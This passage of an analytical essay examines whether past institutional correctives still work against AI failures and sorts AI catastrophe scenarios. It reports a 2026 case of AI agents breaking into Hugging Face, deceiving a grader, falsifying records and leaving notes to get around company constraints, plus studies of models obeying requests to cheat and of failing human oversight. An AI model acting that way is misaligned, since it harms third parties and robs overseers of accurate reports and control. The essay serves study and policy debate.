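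Removing the 198 unsolved tasks would have been even easier. It would have eliminated most of the agents' reasons to cheat, although some agents might have used the message board for tasks that were difficult but possible.

OpenAI emphasizes monitoring more than any other change. It says its current system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is somewhat generous, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the system better at spotting this kind of behavior. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the responders let the run continue.

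OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts addresses this by requiring responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue, unlike on the night before the Challenger launch. Nobody knows yet how well the rule will hold up when a pause threatens an important deadline.

OpenAI could also have kept more of its customer safeguards. In later tests, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by as much as a hundredfold. At that rate, 700 attackers would have been seven. The real effect could be larger, since seven agents might never have built up much of a message board, or smaller, since a single agent found the credentials that the others then used. OpenAI had also locked away the main model by the time it published these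 results, so the tests may have used other models.

A change in the model would also have been enough. The Hugging Face break-in would not have happened if every agent had refused, as a few did. But a company cannot yet ensure that a model refuses every time, though it can disconnect a service within a day. OpenAI's training was making refusal less likely without the company's knowledge, and the agents that refused were probably copies of the same model as those that attacked.

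In the British case, keeping the agent off the open internet would have protected the software project, and that decision was the institute's, not the model developer's. Telling the model the truth about its target would not have helped. Using a newer Claude model might have helped, but the replays did not establish whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

So in both incidents, the people running the tests had a remedy available, but there was no reliable way to fix the model itself. This supports Nguyen and colleagues on who should answer for the 2026 break-ins, and Kapoor and Narayanan on what companies should fix first. The models' behavior still matters, because agents that stayed within their instructions would not have needed such strong barriers.

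The answer may not hold for more capable agents. The remedies look easy in hindsight partly because OpenAI's agents were easy to notice. They wrote their plans in readable language, crashed an internal service and tried to deceive only a grader. But within days they had developed increasingly sophisticated ways to falsify their records, and a later model could use similar methods to deceive people.

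One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic, and take it as evidence that dangerous behavior becomes visible while agents are still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. That may continue to be true, but everyone in this debate is reasoning from incidents that somebody noticed. Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI did. If an agent had hidden from both companies, neither side of the debate would have known to count the incident.

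## Do the correctives that ended past failures still work?

The break-in at Hugging Face stopped because people noticed it, locked the agents out and eventually shut them down. Older institutional failures ended similarly, when an employee refused an order or told a reporter about it, when outsiders objected until someone in power had to respond, or when an inquiry found the cause and the organization changed. AI does not affect all of these correctives in the same way.

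### Refusal by the people who carry out orders

Someone ordered to do something dishonest may refuse, as a clerk might when a manager asks them to enter false figures. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people give such orders to software instead.

In the basic task, a participant watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each result and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and always reporting a six earned 60. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for each possible roll. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports (honest, partly dishonest or all sixes). The rest set a dial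 with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit."

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | about 75% |
| By choosing its training examples | about 50% |
| By setting its goal | about 15% |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to tell the program to lie. The 15 percent figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as cheating. A person who stopped one notch away may not have considered it a lie. But even when cheating required spelling out a dishonest rule, about a quarter of people cheated, compared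 with 5 percent of those who reported in person.

Another study tested whether human and AI agents obey instructions to cheat. In a die task, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents, and 975 others acted as the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more often. In a second task, hiding income from a tax reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, although they lost money by disobeying. Four language models carried out about 60 percent of such requests in the tax task and 95 percent in the die task.

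The gap grows when a scheme needs several participants. If five clerks must all cooperate and each independently obeys 40 percent of the time, the scheme goes ahead about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). With five AI agents that each obey 95 percent of the time, it goes ahead 77 percent of the time, or closer to 95 percent if they are copies of one model and tend to answer alike. The 1 percent figure is too low for a real office, where colleagues copy each other and a manager can replace anyone who refuses. Robodebt, for example, continued for years with human staff. Still, the calculation shows why some orders have been hard to carry out in organizations that need many people to cooperate.

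Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it did so in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Committing to a plan in advance may help people cooperate in that game, whereas the die task rewards them for keeping their intentions vague.

### Could models trained to refuse take the clerk's place?

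The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their cheating rates are a poor guide to current models, but the attempts to make them refuse are more informative. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was enough to make GPT-4 refuse, the oldest of the four, but the other three mostly kept cheating in the die task. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's message, reliably changed their behavior. A company could add such bans automatically, but it would have to anticipate each kind of dishonesty.

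In 2026, a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but most of those on the message board took part. If developers could make refusal reliable, it would in one respect be a better check than a human clerk, because every copy would refuse and a corrupt official could not find a more willing one.

An official whose orders a model refuses could look for a different model, or retrain one whose weights are public. Whoever controls the training also decides which orders the model will refuse, and no government has ever had that much control over its clerks' consciences. Any trick that gets one copy of a model to comply will probably work on all of them.

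Trained refusal also can't safely replace everything a clerk could do to resist. A model that declines a task and stops leaves people in charge, but one that secretly contacts a journalist or sabotages the work has gone beyond its instructions, and its owners would have the same trouble correcting it whether its reasons were good or bad. So AI clearly weakens refusal as a corrective wherever it replaces people who might have refused, and developers can only partly restore it.

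### Disclosure by insiders

Some AI company employees still speak publicly about the risks. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger kept his job, unlike the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed.

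Employees also told reporters about incidents that outsiders could not have seen. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while." It also cites a Reuters report that an agent had left notes in OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently to tell future versions of itself how to get around the company's constraints. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents that stay inside their own systems.

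AI has so far had little effect on this corrective and could even strengthen it, since Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. But employees can disclose only what they know. If agents do most of the work and other models read the logs, a failure may be fully recorded without any human having seen the record.

### Human review of automated decisions

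Organizations that automate a decision usually promise that a person will check it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for such checks, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others let an official overrule the machine, and the most demanding require "meaningful" review by someone who understands the system.

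Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works reliably. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on each one. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, they frequently do so to detain people it recommended releasing. Explanations can make reviewers trust a wrong recommendation more, and people keep deferring to automated systems even after training and instructions to verify the results. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who caught many of their screening tool's errors.

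Most of these systems produced a single score or match, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps, and a reviewer who checks only the result can miss a serious mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's work.

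That kind of review takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Watching agents while they work is even harder, because the reviewer has to understand each step before the next one happens. The report concludes that a pause button is little use to people who can't tell when to press it. If companies still rely on users to catch mistakes, those users become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", meaning they are blamed for the failures of a system over which they had limited control.

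*The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) adds that better AI can make oversight worse, because reviewers who do less of the work themselves lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65 percent, while the best model's score rose from 39 percent in late 2023 to about 94 percent by 2026.

The paradox matters less for ordinary mistakes than it may seem. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer catches half, so 50 get through. A better tool makes only 20 errors in the same number of decisions, but the reviewer has become inattentive and catches two, so 18 get through. Losing careful review is serious if the remaining errors are much worse than the old ones or if the system hides them, because the tool's good average record would have made the reviewer less careful.

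*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they ignore AI advice just when they need it most. It concludes that they should commit in advance to following the advice, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. This could be sensible for a medical tool with independently measured accuracy, but it would be reckless for an agent that might be misaligned, because the commitment would still bind people when the agent was working against them.

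Green's own proposal is more useful for that case. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. An honest test of Robodebt's income averaging under such a rule would probably have exposed the error before anyone received a debt notice. Passi and Singh also want organizations to decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its passwords and demand its records.

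Adding reviewers without that authority would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) points out that the same problem could look like odd model behavior to a researcher, a suspicious login to a security system, and an outage to infrastructure staff. He wants OpenAI to give its safety team the findings from all three and the power to refuse a restart.

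AI therefore weakens the review of individual decisions, the kind of review most laws and companies rely on. It does much less damage to review before deployment, when people have time to run tests and can still decide not to deploy. AI can also help reviewers with records too large for anyone to read, as it did in the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, but then the reviewers have to trust the model that reads them.

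### Outside opposition and the backlash of 2026

When nobody inside an institution corrects it, outsiders can strike, protest, sue or vote. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment largely leave out these responses. Jedlička points out that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe many feedback loops, but only ones that make matters worse. In both accounts, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

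Jedlička expects conflict instead. People whose income depends on AI may form one political bloc, and people who have lost work or autonomy to it may form another. Many of those who lose jobs will be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than earlier workers did. Countries will also respond differently, so even a permanent loss of influence in one need not spread to all. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before it arrives.

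Not all of the paper's historical cases support optimism. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. The farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that those machines did not return on the old scale. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when studios still needed them to write scripts.

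Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on that need, which is the implicit alignment they describe, so Jedlička's objection is strongest while institutions still depend on people. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves may partly reflect survivorship bias.

The events of 2026 fit the prediction of conflict better than that of a quiet slide. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) described a surge of public and congressional outrage. People were reacting largely to what AI might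 soon do, as the idea of a social singularity predicts.

But much of the pressure in this episode came from the industry's own employees and executives, who have unusual leverage because companies still need them, unlike the displaced workers Jedlička has in mind. The US government was also unpersuaded, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying "We can't pause" because China would not. The public was reacting to a break-in with a date, a victim and a company to blame. A slow loss of wages or political influence might never produce an event like that, so the backlash is better evidence about accidents than about gradual disempowerment.

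AI has not yet weakened outside opposition, and frightening incidents may have strengthened it. But that opposition could weaken later, when people need it most.

### How the nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is a good model of learning after a failure, partly because there had been a warning. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators made a similar mistake. The reactor was running at low power, so little happened. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel. Nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced that situation 13 months later.

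Barkett and colleagues add that staff at Three Mile Island had for years handled minor faults with informal workarounds, which became standard practice. A commission appointed by President Carter could compel testimony and reported within seven months. It blamed how the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had approached safety.

The regulator issued no new operating licenses for almost a year. It required better control rooms and training, and eventually stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant. Operators learned to respond to what the instruments showed even when they couldn't identify the cause, which addressed Perrow's worry about unexpected combinations of faults.

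The companies also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sent experienced staff to inspect other companies' plants and shared reports of faults. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that the institute worked because every company knew that one more accident anywhere could close the whole industry. The regulator's power to shut a plant also gave the institute's advice more weight.

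No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. But the lessons did not reach the Soviet Union, which had a far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. In the United States, as at NASA, the lessons worked for a while, then faded and had to be reinforced. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick. The regulator had let the plant postpone an inspection.

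The industry also had favorable conditions for learning. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and the damaged reactor stayed where it was. Most other plants kept running the same designs for decades, so a lesson that took two years to apply was still useful.

### How companies and governments responded to the 2026 incidents

OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models after the break-in, according to Axios, and slowed work on Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, only eight days after METR published the independent investigation of the break-in.

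On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the July attack might be able to take over the entire internet. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had backed a slower pace by the end of the day.

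Critics suspected self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning it and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The nuclear case suggests that the industry can do part of the policing if a regulator backs it up. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law letting the government block unsafe models. In November, Amodei followed his first essay with proposed principles for legislation.

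Congress has been slower. A Senate inquiry into the break-in had begun by September. OpenAI has backed independent safety checks in a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, although the New York legislator Alex Bores says the company had worked to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states such as Massachusetts. A separate bill, introduced a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would require companies to report serious AI incidents. CNAS argues that the government also needs people who can assess such reports. The government's main center for testing advanced AI receives about $10 million a year, compared with roughly $88 million for the British institute. In July, no agency oversaw models that companies used only internally.

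Three states have gone further. California's law, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law takes effect the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. All three laws predate the investigations of the break-in, so they are mainly a way to learn from future accidents, not a response to what those investigations found.

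The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. These investigations would come closer to the nuclear model than anything companies have offered voluntarily.

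President Carter's commission could demand answers about the company and the regulator. In the July investigation, METR worked within a scope agreed with OpenAI that excluded the company's own response. Singh notes that METR acknowledges that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its main conclusions.

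These weaknesses come from law and politics, and governments could fix them without any advance in AI research. AI incidents are easier to learn from in one way, because investigators can replay them, as the British institute did, whereas nobody could rerun the Three Mile Island accident with the pumps left on.

But AI also shortens the time available to act on a finding. Developers replace their models within months, so a finding may describe a system that is already out of use. Publishing it also creates a new risk because models, unlike reactors, can learn from explanations of how they fail, either in training or by looking them up. OpenAI's agents had read the paper describing their own test, and a later model could learn from accident reports how investigators caught earlier ones. On balance, the lessons are harder to apply in time, even though AI makes failures easier to diagnose.

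### Would there be a second try?

Learning from an accident also requires that people survive it with enough power to change something. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the failure that matters most would not allow this. Developers can test and correct an AI while it is too weak to overpower humanity, but those tests show only how a weak system behaves. The methods for controlling an AI must already work the first time one is strong enough to overpower humanity, in conditions nobody could safely test beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

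Yudkowsky and Soares claim that even if weaker AI systems produce warnings, people may not learn from them what they need to know about stronger systems. The Hugging Face attack gives this some support, because a company that learns to catch agents that deceive a grader may still be unprepared for agents that deceive people.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk. Because nobody can predict every failure, they want to limit the damage from failures and preserve the ability to recover. They argue that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies would make society more fragile, because a failure at one of them could do more harm. They also reject the idea of a single decisive test. On their account, a dangerous system has to get past many separate defenses, and people learn each time it gets past one.

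These positions differ mainly on how quickly a failure could spread beyond repair. Amodei thinks the internet takeover he fears might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it would still leave governments and engineers in place to respond and try again. An AI that controlled weapons, or the factories and power plants that people depend on, might not leave them that chance.

Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that the first serious AI failure has a 0.1 percent chance of being irreversible, and that this chance doubles with each later failure as models become more capable. Society would then have about a 97 percent chance of getting through the first five failures without an irreversible one, but only about a 28 percent chance of getting through ten. Learning from failure would probably work if society needed five failures to learn enough,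 but probably not if it needed ten.

In this example, resilience makes each failure less likely to be irreversible, and slower development gives people more time to learn before the next, more dangerous one. Neither helps much if the early failures go unnoticed, because people would then reach the dangerous ones without having learned anything.

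## How the main catastrophe scenarios sort

What people can learn from an early AI failure depends on the kind of failure. An inquiry into a missed warning may help an organization catch the next one, but it will help less against an agent that hides its actions. Several researchers have sorted AI catastrophes into kinds, but they weren't trying to separate old failures from new ones, and each of their classifications groups some old and new dangers together.

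### Four existing classifications

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by source. People may use AI to do harm on purpose (malicious use), competition may push companies and militaries into unsafe choices (AI race), a complex organization may have an accident (organizational risks), or the AI itself may be hard to control (rogue AIs).

Sorting scenarios by source works well until an event has two sources. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after the company had missed several warnings, so the break-in belongs under both organizational risks and rogue AIs. The AI race category also combines arms races, which are old, with the displacement of humanity by AI systems that outcompete it, which would be new.

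Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability, so their categories depend only on who made the AI and what those people expected or intended. The categories cover every case, but Critch and Russell admit this proves little, since one could also sort all risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month.

These categories can separate similar systems and group very different ones. Suppose a company released a scheming model, expecting no serious harm, and the model took over the world. That would count as "worse than expected," as would a popular product that causes problems for people who don't use it. None of the categories depends on what the AI does when someone tries to correct it.

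Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing at something
- whether a human or an AI acts
- whether one agent or many are involved
- whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on each other
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
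- whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on effect

Chin also names a historical precedent for each of six risks, so this classification comes closest to addressing continuity with past failures. But none of its dimensions covers whether people can undo the harm. In Chin's summary, biological attacks and cyberattacks differ only in who acts. The summary leaves out that a hospital can restore its computers from a backup after a cyberattack but can't revive patients killed in a biological attack.

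*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates four ways a catastrophe could start (misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition) from three ways it could end (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment). It argues that every step in between needs its own evidence. It also points out that automated planning, learning from feedback and copying software all have long histories, and that what is new is how easily general-purpose models combine them. This view of the technology is sensible, but it leaves open which of the old remedies would still work.

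### The eight scenarios and the four questions

The table below applies the four questions to the six scenarios listed at the start and to two more, military escalation and polycrisis. In military escalation, automated decisions help turn a crisis into a war. In a polycrisis, several AI harms make each other worse until society cannot cope. "Yes" always counts toward continuity, and "in part" means the answer depends on the version of the scenario.

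| Scenario | Precedent for the cause? | Precedent for the outcome? | Working correctives? | No resisting agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational accident | Yes. NASA and Boeing made the same mistakes. | Yes, up to thousands of deaths, as at Bhopal in 1984. | In part. Inquiries work, but companies replace models quickly. | Yes, unless the model behaves well only in tests. |
| Bad metrics and scattered responsibility | In part. Hospitals and Robodebt chased bad numbers, but people could still check them. | No. No whole society has lost its say this way. | In part. A court can stop one agency more easily than hundreds of firms. | Yes, if the systems only chase scores. |
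| Gradual disempowerment | No. No state or economy has ever run without people. | No. Groups have lost their influence, but never everyone. | In part. Strikes and votes work while institutions need people. | Yes. |
| Takeover by scheming agents | No. Spies are old, but identical copies with one hidden aim are not. | No. | In part. They work while tests can reveal the aim. | No. |
| Biological or cyber attack with AI help | Yes. Cults, individuals and states have attacked in these ways. | In part. Natural pandemics have killed millions, but attacks have not. | In part. Vaccines and software fixes work, but nobody can recall a public model. | No, though the agent is usually a human attacker. |
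| Military escalation | Yes. False alarms have brought nuclear powers close to war. | In part. There have been world wars, but no nuclear war between great powers. | In part. An officer can refuse only with time and a place in the chain of command. | Yes. |
| Seizure of power by a small group | No. Coups are common, but all of them needed soldiers. | In part. No dictatorship has been global or permanent. | Mostly no. AI replaces the people who could have refused. | No. The plotters resist, and their AI may too. |
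| Polycrisis | Yes. Inequality, distrust and overload have weakened states before. | In part. Civilizations have collapsed, but never all at once. | In part. The harms themselves wear the correctives down. | Yes at first, though takeover is one possible ending. |

Organizational accident is the only scenario close to fully continuous, and only if the harm stays on the scale of earlier industrial disasters. Seizure of power, like takeover by scheming agents, doesn't get a clear yes in any column. That result is more surprising, because seizure of power sounds like one of the oldest dangers in politics.

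### Biological and cyber attacks with AI help

In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. Aum had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. Some people already want to kill on a huge scale, and a lack of skill has been one of the things stopping them.

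AI could supply some of that skill. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create a new pathogen, and they expect AI to raise the number by orders of magnitude. If each of those people had a one in ten million chance of releasing a pathogen in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be about 0.3 percent. With three million such people, it would be about 26 percent, although the crime and the motives would be the same.

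That calculation treats everyone who gets good advice as a competent laboratory scientist, so it probably overstates the danger. In 2022 researchers modified a drug-design AI to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. But these were only designs, and an attacker would still have had to make and spread the chemicals. The useful measure is what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls "uplift," or how much more a person can do with AI than with ordinary sources, and good answers to written questions do not show that someone could succeed in a laboratory.

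In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, says he thinks attackers who want weapons of mass destruction need materials, production and a way to avoid detection as well as information, but that biological weapons depend on information more than the others do. Because public models keep improving, he expects refusals by commercial models only to provide time to build better defenses, such as early detection of viruses and screening of DNA orders.

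He is more optimistic about cyberattacks, where he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end. Companies neglect security partly because fixing bugs takes programmers away from new features, and cheap programming by AI would ease that conflict. Small organizations could also have AI install updates and watch their networks around the clock. The WannaCry attack of 2017 fits this argument well. It cost the British health service £92 million, according to *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025). Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed it.

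Barak concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, so the balance could get worse before it gets better. He also assumes that the defenders' AI is on their side. Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so a cyberattack no longer needs a human attacker. An attack without one is closer to takeover by misaligned agents, and police experience with criminals is less useful against it.

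### Military escalation

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether a war had started. It carried a nuclear torpedo. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the captain and the political officer agreed to fire it, which would have been enough on any other submarine in the area. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. People on board gave differing accounts of how close the captain came to firing.

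A case from September 1983 is a closer match for automated decisions. A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to assess the report. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, and prevented the error from going further.

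Military AI could remove that person or those minutes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that no AI has to decide to start a war. One side's system may misread an exercise and react, the other side's may respond to that reaction, and each government may feel it has less time to check than its rival.

Automated trading systems reacted to each other in this way during the 2010 flash crash, and an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped end it. Two hostile armies have no authority over them that can impose a pause, as an exchange can on its traders, so they would have to agree on one in advance and trust each other to keep to it.

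*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes another route to war, which doesn't require automated weapons. A government that believes advanced AI will give its rival a decisive military advantage has a reason to attack before the rival finishes building it. This belief could start a war even if it is false. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason, so this cause of war is familiar too.

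### Seizure of power without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start from the fact that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. They describe three ways AI could end a ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into models that the army and government later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, persuasion or hacking.

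Chile shows how much taking and keeping power has depended on other people's cooperation. In September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and began 17 years of dictatorship. Chin uses the coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover because it was covert, fast and hard to reverse. The coup is a better precedent for a human seizure of power, especially given how the dictatorship ended. In 1988 General Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on extending his rule. Fernando Matthei, the head of the air force and a member of the ruling junta, told reporters that Pinochet had lost, and he then refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. A dictator with an automated army would not have needed Matthei's agreement.

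Barak makes the same point about officials. He worries about AI systems that would not "leak, whistleblow, or resign" if a government told them to pursue its opponents. But he does not want developers to respond by building models that resist, partly because he thinks a model cannot judge well enough. A human employee can go home, talk to a neighbor and read the news, while an AI in a classified facility may have only the information its operators give it.

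Barak proposes instead to use AI to watch the government. People could let an AI monitor read secret files that they would not show a human inspector, because they can erase its memory. Nobody could hide wrongdoing from it in a huge volume of documents. This could improve on existing oversight, but only if a court, a legislature or the press controls the monitor. Barak notes that American courts and legislators have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

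The plotters may also lose control of their own coup. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power and cannot easily use other humans to check it. If the AI had a hidden aim, the plotters would have removed the obstacles to it.

### Interacting harms that add up to collapse

Bales asks what could go wrong if none of this happens suddenly. His polycrisis model assumes that no single actor dominates the world at first, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI seeks unlimited power. He argues that AI will cause several different harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that these will interact and do much more damage together than separately. He concludes that the combined damage could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

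The claim about interaction is the important one. Bales defends it by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest, in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which makes the state less capable.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private clinics and gated communities, so they have less reason to act.
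- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Suppose three kinds of crisis each have a 10 percent chance of happening in a given year, and each costs $10 billion. The expected total is $3 billion a year. If the three always strike in the same year, the bad years are much worse, but the expected total is still $3 billion. Now suppose the government can handle only two crises at once, and a neglected third crisis costs $50 billion. If the crises are independent, all three coincide on average once in 1,000 years, and the expected total rises only to $3.04 billion. If they always strike together, it rises to $7 billion. A polycrisis therefore needs both shared causes and limited capacity to respond.

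Bales describes three possible endings. A few people or countries could gain extreme power, AI systems could end up making most important decisions, or misaligned AI could take over a society too weakened to stop it. He thinks an AI could take over such a society with less capability than it would need today.

He claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve study, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help. He also says that one harm can prevent others, because a dramatic accident may lead to careful regulation. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had some of this effect.

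Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will most likely be a "hot mess," his term for a combination of many factors with no single decisive event. This is some support for Bales, but Barak defines the category so broadly that almost any complicated disaster would fit. (He doesn't mean the inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues studied under the same name.)

### One mixed scenario, step by step

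Most of these scenarios are chains of events, and a real catastrophe would probably combine several rows of the table. The invented example below involves an organizational accident, a bad metric, a misaligned agent and a military crisis.

| Step | Familiar or new? |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI company shortens its tests of a new agent to keep up with a rival. | Familiar. Schedule pressure also shaped decisions at NASA and Boeing. |
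| 2. Training rewards the agent for reporting few errors, so it learns to conceal them. | Familiar. English ambulance trusts "corrected" their response times. |
| 3. A defense ministry puts the agent in charge of watching its networks, because a hostile country has automated too. | Familiar. Arms races have often hurried new weapons into service. |
| 4. The officers who review its reports get used to approving them. | Familiar. People defer to automated systems even after training. |
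| 5. The ministry assigns copies of the same model to check the agent, and they conceal its errors as well. | New. Human inspectors can be corrupt, but they are not copies of the person they inspect. |
| 6. Criminals break into an air-defense network, and the agent wrongly blames the hostile country. | Familiar. Soviet satellites reported an attack that was not happening. |
| 7. Leaders with 20 minutes to decide strike first. | Familiar as a near miss. |

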